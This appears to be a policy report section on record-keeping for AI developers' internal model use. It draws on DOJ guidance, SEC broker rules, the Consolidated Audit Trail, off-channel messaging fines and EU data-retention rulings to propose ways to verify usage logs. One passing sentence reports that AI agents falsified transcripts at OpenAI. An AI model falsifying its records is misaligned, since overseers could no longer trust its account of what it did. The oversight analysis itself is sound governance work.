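DOJ guidance tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and AI systems did, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*. The account should include human instructions, decisions and warnings. Prosecutors may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

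A metadata log alone would probably not pass this test, because it leaves out the instructions. A content log would come much closer to passing. But after agents falsified transcripts at OpenAI, a company might also have to provide evidence that its log is genuine, such as hashes that an outsider holds.

Under the guidance, prosecutors should examine choices such as zero data retention and ask whether they were reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. A bank whose AI provider stored nothing could answer that it kept its own copy of the prompts and outputs. The example does not exactly fit a developer using its own model, because there is no outside provider, but prosecutors could ask much the same questions if the developer deleted its staff's prompts every night.

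None of this creates a duty to keep logs. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular record-keeping procedure. A weak compliance program is not normally a crime in itself. Prosecutors would apply the test while investigating a possible offense, and breaking a voluntary 14-day wait is not an offense unless the company had, for example, defrauded investors by lying about the wait.

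The guidance may still affect what companies keep. Logs can incriminate a company as well as clear it, so a cautious lawyer might once have recommended deleting them quickly. That advice is riskier if prosecutors may treat missing records as a sign of a poor compliance program. The guidance also lets prosecutors credit a company for detecting misconduct early and reporting it, which is easier with good logs. It is unclear how much weight prosecutors will give these factors, and the department's task force may revise the guidance.

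### Federal preemption and pending proposals

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 by its terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Trump administration has opposed separate state rules. In a January 2026 memorandum on the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general repeated the president's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The task force can challenge state laws in court but cannot repeal them. MultiState suggests that New York's law may be better able to survive a challenge because it covers only models with a link to the state.

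A federal rule could also replace part of the state laws without litigation. Both states may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, although New York would still want copies of the reports. The quarterly summaries would still be required.

Anthropic (2026) argues that Congress should preempt state laws only if it adopts a federal system at least as strong as the company's own proposal. That proposal would require developers to publish a risk report every six months and to cover substantially riskier internal models in it, but it would not require them to keep usage logs.

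The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would let regulators request a developer's code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper found that the bill could be enforced only after a company released a system externally, and they list no log-keeping duty among its provisions. A regulator could not tell from an unreleased model's weights who had used it, because running a model does not change its weights.

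## What record-keeping law for brokers and telephone companies achieved

AI laws leave developers free to delete most of their usage logs, but some older industries have been required to keep records for decades. American stockbrokers have been subject to a federal retention rule since 1948, and telephone companies have to keep details of long-distance calls. Regulators have learned a lot from these records, but they have also had to deal with firms that lost records or never made them.

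### What brokers must keep

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sets most retention periods for brokers' records in Rule 17a-4. The current text is *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A broker must keep its daily list of purchases and sales for at least six years and its business communications, including memos between colleagues, for at least three. Both must be easily accessible for the first two years. The broker must keep reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts for only 18 months, and minute books for as long as the company exists.

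In *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (OMB.report, 2025), the SEC describes the records required of brokers as mostly standard ones that any prudent business would keep. A broker that lost track of its trades would soon lose money, but an AI developer might not notice for months that it had lost track of how its staff used a model.

The rule also governs how brokers store electronic records. From 1997, they had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many". The SEC chair's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* traces this requirement to the era of recordable CDs. In 2022, the SEC kept write-once storage as an option but also allowed ordinary storage if the broker's system keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements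 for Broker-Dealers*.

Suppose a clerk changes a stored trade from 500 shares to 5,000. Write-once storage keeps the original and saves the correction as a new record. The audit-trail option lets the clerk edit the record, but the system must log the change, the time and the clerk's identity, and be able to recreate the original. This option is more convenient, but the regulator has to trust the broker's software to log every edit. Storing hashes with an outside party would reduce the need for that trust, but the rule does not require it.

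The audit trail covers only final records. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), a broker must track changes to its finished daily list of trades, but not each update to the list during the day. An AI rule should not copy this distinction, because a developer could then treat the 600 rounds of the overnight job as drafts and keep only the agent's morning report. The rule would have to define each request to the model as a record.

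### How regulators get access

A broker must be ready to produce any stored record immediately, in a form that people can read and a form that computers can use. It must also file a signed promise that someone will retrieve the records for regulators if the firm fails to. Before 2022, that person had to be an outsider with access to the system, according to Davis Polk (2022). The broker can now choose either an outsider or a senior executive of its own, who can appoint colleagues to help but remains responsible.

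A company that stores a broker's records must also promise to let the SEC examine them and to supply complete copies. A cloud provider can instead promise to assist SEC examiners "within its ability" and not to obstruct them, if the broker can reach the records without the provider's help.

An AI law could copy most of this. A named executive at the developer would be responsible for producing usage logs, and Amazon or Google would promise not to block access to logs on their servers. Both measures would help if a developer were slow or uncooperative. A signed promise would help less if the executive took part in hiding the records, so the older requirement for an outsider, a role an embedded evaluator could fill, suits internal AI use better.

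### One database for the whole market

Under Rule 17a-4, each firm keeps its own records. For trading data, the SEC also had the exchanges build a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

Regulators used to request trading data on paper forms known as blue sheets. The electronic version they introduced in the late 1980s covers only completed trades, so it cannot show spoofing, in which a trader places orders to move the price and cancels them before they are filled. Separate audit trails for Nasdaq stocks and for options followed in 1996 and 2000. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), combining these sources was slow and prone to error. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The SEC proposed the CAT on May 26, according to its *Rule 613 (Consolidated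 Audit Trail)*.

The CAT collects a report each time someone places, routes, changes, cancels or fills an order. Consider an order to buy 1,000 shares:

1. Broker A reports receiving the order from a customer, and then reports sending it to broker B.
2. Broker B reports receiving it from A, and then reports sending it to an exchange.
3. The exchange reports receiving it from B and selling the customer 600 shares.
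4. Broker A reports that the customer cancelled the other 400, and B and the exchange report the same.

The CAT's software links these reports by their shared order numbers and gives the whole chain a single identifier. One firm's omission can therefore be detected from another firm's reports. If broker B failed to report step 2, for example, A's report of sending the order would have no match.

The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, but the exchanges did not report the system fully operational until July 2024. The SEC had expected about 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day.

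The SEC had also expected the database to cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The industry had already spent more than $500 million building the system, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

### How the CAT has shrunk

The SEC has cut costs by reducing what the CAT does. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) lists several rounds of cuts. In December 2024, the SEC stopped requiring the CAT to link quotes from options market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell options. In September 2025, it relaxed the deadline for linking orders by the day after a trade, though the final links come five days after the trade. In March 2026, it let the operators delete data more than three years old (Markets Media, *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years*, 2026).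 The 2026 budget was about $156 million, still almost three times the original estimate.

Because of privacy objections, the SEC also ended the collection of customers' names, addresses and birth years in January 2026 and allowed the exchanges to delete those already in the database. Regulators can still use the CAT to follow one anonymous customer's trades across several brokers, but they must ask a broker separately to find out who the customer is.

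Opponents have also challenged the CAT in court. In July 2025, a federal appeals court ruled for Citadel Securities and a trade group against the CAT's funding plan (Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025)). It did so mainly because the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The temporary replacement splits the cost of each trade's data three ways, between the exchange and the two brokers. By April 2026, opponents had challenged that plan too, and another lawsuit disputed the SEC's authority to require the database.

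On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed running the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) itself, with money from Congress. The plan aims to save more than $100 million a year, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). Brokers would still report much the same data. The American Securities Association, a trade group that welcomed the proposal, called the existing system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". It had made a similar complaint in July after SEC case files leaked, according to *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026).

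The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards and retain proof for three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments are due by January 25, 2027. A verifier comparing an AI developer's log with a power meter would also need clocks that agree, but a one-second error would hardly matter in a search for six missing hours.

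### Messages that firms never recorded

Bankers and brokers easily got around Rule 17a-4 by discussing business over text messages and WhatsApp on their personal phones, because their employers' systems kept no copies of those messages.

In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted to widespread failures of this kind and agreed to pay $125 million, according to *J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* in New York University's securities enforcement database (SEED). Sixteen Wall Street firms settled for a total of $1.1 billion in September 2022 (Greenberg Traurig, *SEC collects $390 million in latest crack down on off-channel communications*). In August 2024, another 26 firms agreed to pay a total of more than $390 million (SEC, *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined*, 2024). Supervisors and senior managers were among those involved, according to Finextra's *SEC penalises 26 more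 firms over WhatsApp communications*, so the staff who should have enforced the rule sometimes broke it.

By the end of its 2024 financial year, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and collected over $2 billion in penalties, according to figures quoted in BCLP's *SEC off-channel communications enforcement sweep continues*. Compliance Week puts the total at nearly $3.6 billion, including penalties from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. In January 2025, 12 more firms agreed to pay a total of $63 million. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* suggested this might be the final round.

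The SEC could fine these firms without proving that any message concerned fraud. It only had to show that staff had discussed business on an app the firm did not archive. The most useful lesson for AI is that a regulator would not have to prove what a run was for if the law made it an offense to run an unreleased model outside the logged system. An engineer who loaded the weights directly onto spare chips would break the law even if the work was a harmless test.

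The regulator would still have to discover the unlogged run. A WhatsApp message leaves a copy on at least two phones, one of which may belong to a client or a rival firm, but the run might leave little evidence beyond an engineer's memory. Regulators would therefore depend more on employees who come forward and on companies that report themselves. Three of the 26 firms charged in August 2024 paid lower penalties because they had reported themselves. An AI company would have less reason to do so if it thought nobody else could find out, or if the fine was small. California's maximum fine for a violation of its AI law is $1 million, less than 1% of what JPMorgan paid in 2021.

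### The emails JPMorgan deleted

JPMorgan also lost records by mistake. In June 2019, its staff deleted about 47 million emails and other messages from January through April 2018, held in about 8,700 mailboxes (NYU SEED). The bank should have kept them for three years. An outside archiving company had assured the bank in writing that the messages were marked for preservation, but some were not, according to JD Supra.

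JPMorgan did not notice the deletion until October 2019 and told the SEC in January 2020, according to The TRADE. By then, regulators had asked for the messages in at least 12 investigations. The SEC said the effect on those investigations was "unknown – and unknowable" (Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges*). The bank paid $4 million, about a thirtieth of its penalty for the unrecorded messages.

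A lower fine for accidentally losing records seems fair, but if it is much smaller than the penalty for the misconduct a log would reveal, a dishonest company may delete the log and claim it was an accident. The SEC could not tell whether the missing emails contained anything important, and an AI regulator would have the same problem with a missing week of prompts.

The bank could have caught the error before the deletion by putting a few marked emails in each group of mailboxes and trying to delete them. An AI evaluator could similarly send a new model some test requests every week and check a month later that the log still contained them. This would also catch gaps like the one in Anthropic's contractor pipeline.

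### Telephone records in the United States

American telephone companies have to keep less than brokers do. The Federal Communications Commission requires them to retain billing information on toll calls for 18 months, including the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call. They do not have to keep the conversation. In 1986, the commission extended the retention period from six months to 18 at the Justice Department's request.

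The rule worked well when companies charged for each long-distance call, because they needed the same details for billing. As flat-rate plans became common, companies had less need to list individual calls. The Justice Department complained in 2006 that this had made the rule much less useful to investigators. Internal AI use presents the same problem because developers don't bill their own engineers for it, so a law that covered only the records needed for billing would not cover internal use.

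Under the Stored Communications Act, an American government agency can also order a communications provider to keep its existing records for 90 days, and can renew the order for another 90. The order doesn't need a judge's approval, but it doesn't let the agency see the records.

A freeze is a good compromise because it affects only records that somebody has a reason to want, but it cannot recover records a company has already deleted. For internal AI use, it would work only if developers normally kept their logs for longer than outsiders take to learn that a model exists. Keeping logs for eighteen months would have been long enough for both Mythos Preview and GPT-4.

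### Why Europe's retention law failed

The European Union adopted a broader law, the Data Retention Directive, in 2006, after the terrorist bombings in Madrid and London. It required member states to make telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where. Companies had to keep these records for between six months and two years. The directive excluded the content of messages.

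The EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down on April 8, 2014, in a case called *Digital Rights Ireland*. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. They also said the directive did not destroy the essence of the right to privacy, because it left out content. But the records together could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships, and keeping them for everyone was a serious intrusion. The judges found that the directive went further than necessary for several reasons:

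- It covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to crime, and made no exception for professional secrets.
- It did not limit which officials could see the data or require a court or independent body to approve access.
- It set the same range of periods for every kind of data, without objective criteria for choosing a period.
- It had weak safeguards against misuse, did not ensure that companies destroyed the data afterward, and did not require them to keep it in the EU.

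Later rulings applied similar reasoning to national laws. In 2016, in *Tele2 Sverige*, the court rejected general retention in Sweden and Britain but said states could require retention targeted at serious crime. In 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, it said states could order general retention for a limited time when facing a serious threat to national security. They could also target particular groups or places, keep users' internet addresses for a limited time, and order companies to freeze existing data. In 2022, the court found a German law too broad, even though it limited retention to ten weeks for most data and four weeks for location data. In 2024, it allowed states to use stored internet addresses against less serious offenses if companies kept them strictly apart from other data.

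It is unclear how much data retention helped Europe fight crime. After Germany's constitutional court struck down the country's retention law in 2010, the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law looked for an effect on how many crimes the police solved and found no sign of a drop. This is weak evidence about rare and serious cases, because most crimes do not depend on phone records.

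### How AI usage logs compare

| Feature | Brokers | Telephone companies | A developer's internal AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 154 trillion events in 2024, across the market | One record per toll call | About 6 million requests a day in the earlier example |
| Format | Detailed common specifications | A few simple facts | Each developer's own |
| Matching record elsewhere | Other brokers and the exchange | Often the other person's telephone company | Usually none |
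| Who can interpret it | SEC and exchange staff | Police | A small number of evaluators |
| Whose privacy | Investors and staff | Almost everyone | Employees, and anyone whose data they use |

Volume should not be an obstacle. The CAT handles about 100,000 times as many records a day as the developer in the example would. Its cloud fees in 2024 were $135 million, or about 88 cents per million events. At that rate, the developer's metadata log would cost about $5 a day. The real cost would be higher, because a small system cannot spread software and staff costs over trillions of records, but still minor for a frontier developer. Content logs would be larger but also affordable.

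Agreeing on a format would take more work. A share order has a price, a quantity and a buyer, and everyone in the market knows what these words mean. AI developers may disagree on whether an agent's overnight task is one job or 600, or whether a copy of a model with slightly different weights is a new model. There are only a few frontier developers, so they could probably settle most of these questions much faster than the exchanges did, but deciding what a job's purpose was would still take judgment.

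Regulators also have less experience with AI logs. An SEC examiner can recognize spoofing from a list of orders and cancellations. Few officials could read an AI agent's transcript and tell whether the agent had improved a training method, and AI tools that help them read it can make mistakes.

The privacy objection to AI logs is weaker than the objection to telephone records. A law on internal use would cover perhaps several thousand employees using a work tool at a few companies, while the European directive on telephone data covered telephone users across Europe. The rulings on that directive would not directly decide whether such a law was valid, since workplace monitoring falls under other rules. But the law could avoid the faults the judges found by limiting logging to the most capable models, requiring independent approval before anyone opened an employee's prompts, and setting a date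 for deletion. The judges were more tolerant of the directive partly because it excluded content, so logs that include content would need the strictest limits.

The CAT's troubles also suggest that governments should not collect the logs in one place. A database of every frontier developer's prompts would be an attractive target for anyone trying to steal trade secrets. Under an arrangement like Rule 17a-4, each developer would keep its own records and a regulator would ask for the ones it needed. The SEC has already moved toward this arrangement for investors' names.

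### The missing counterparty

The comparison fails most clearly on matching records. A trade needs a buyer and a seller, and usually passes through several firms that would all have to falsify their records consistently. The CAT could not have worked if one firm had been the customer, both brokers and the exchange. An engineer's request to a developer's internal model, however, goes from one of the developer's computers to another, so no other company has a copy if the developer deletes its record.

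Hugging Face had its own records of an attack, the German wiki had records of some edits, and the cloud providers had records of chip rentals, but none of these covered an engineer's request to a model.

The closest parallel in finance is therefore an internal bank memo, not a trade. Rule 17a-4 requires such memos to be kept even if no outsider ever received them. The SEC enforces that duty through inspections, signed promises and fines, and it has sometimes found out years later that the memos were on WhatsApp. An AI regulator could detect unrecorded activity more easily, because a large model needs a server full of chips, while a memo uses almost no measurable resources. If the developer had to account for every hour those chips were busy, six unexplained hours on one server could be an offense even if no one ever found out what the model had been doing.
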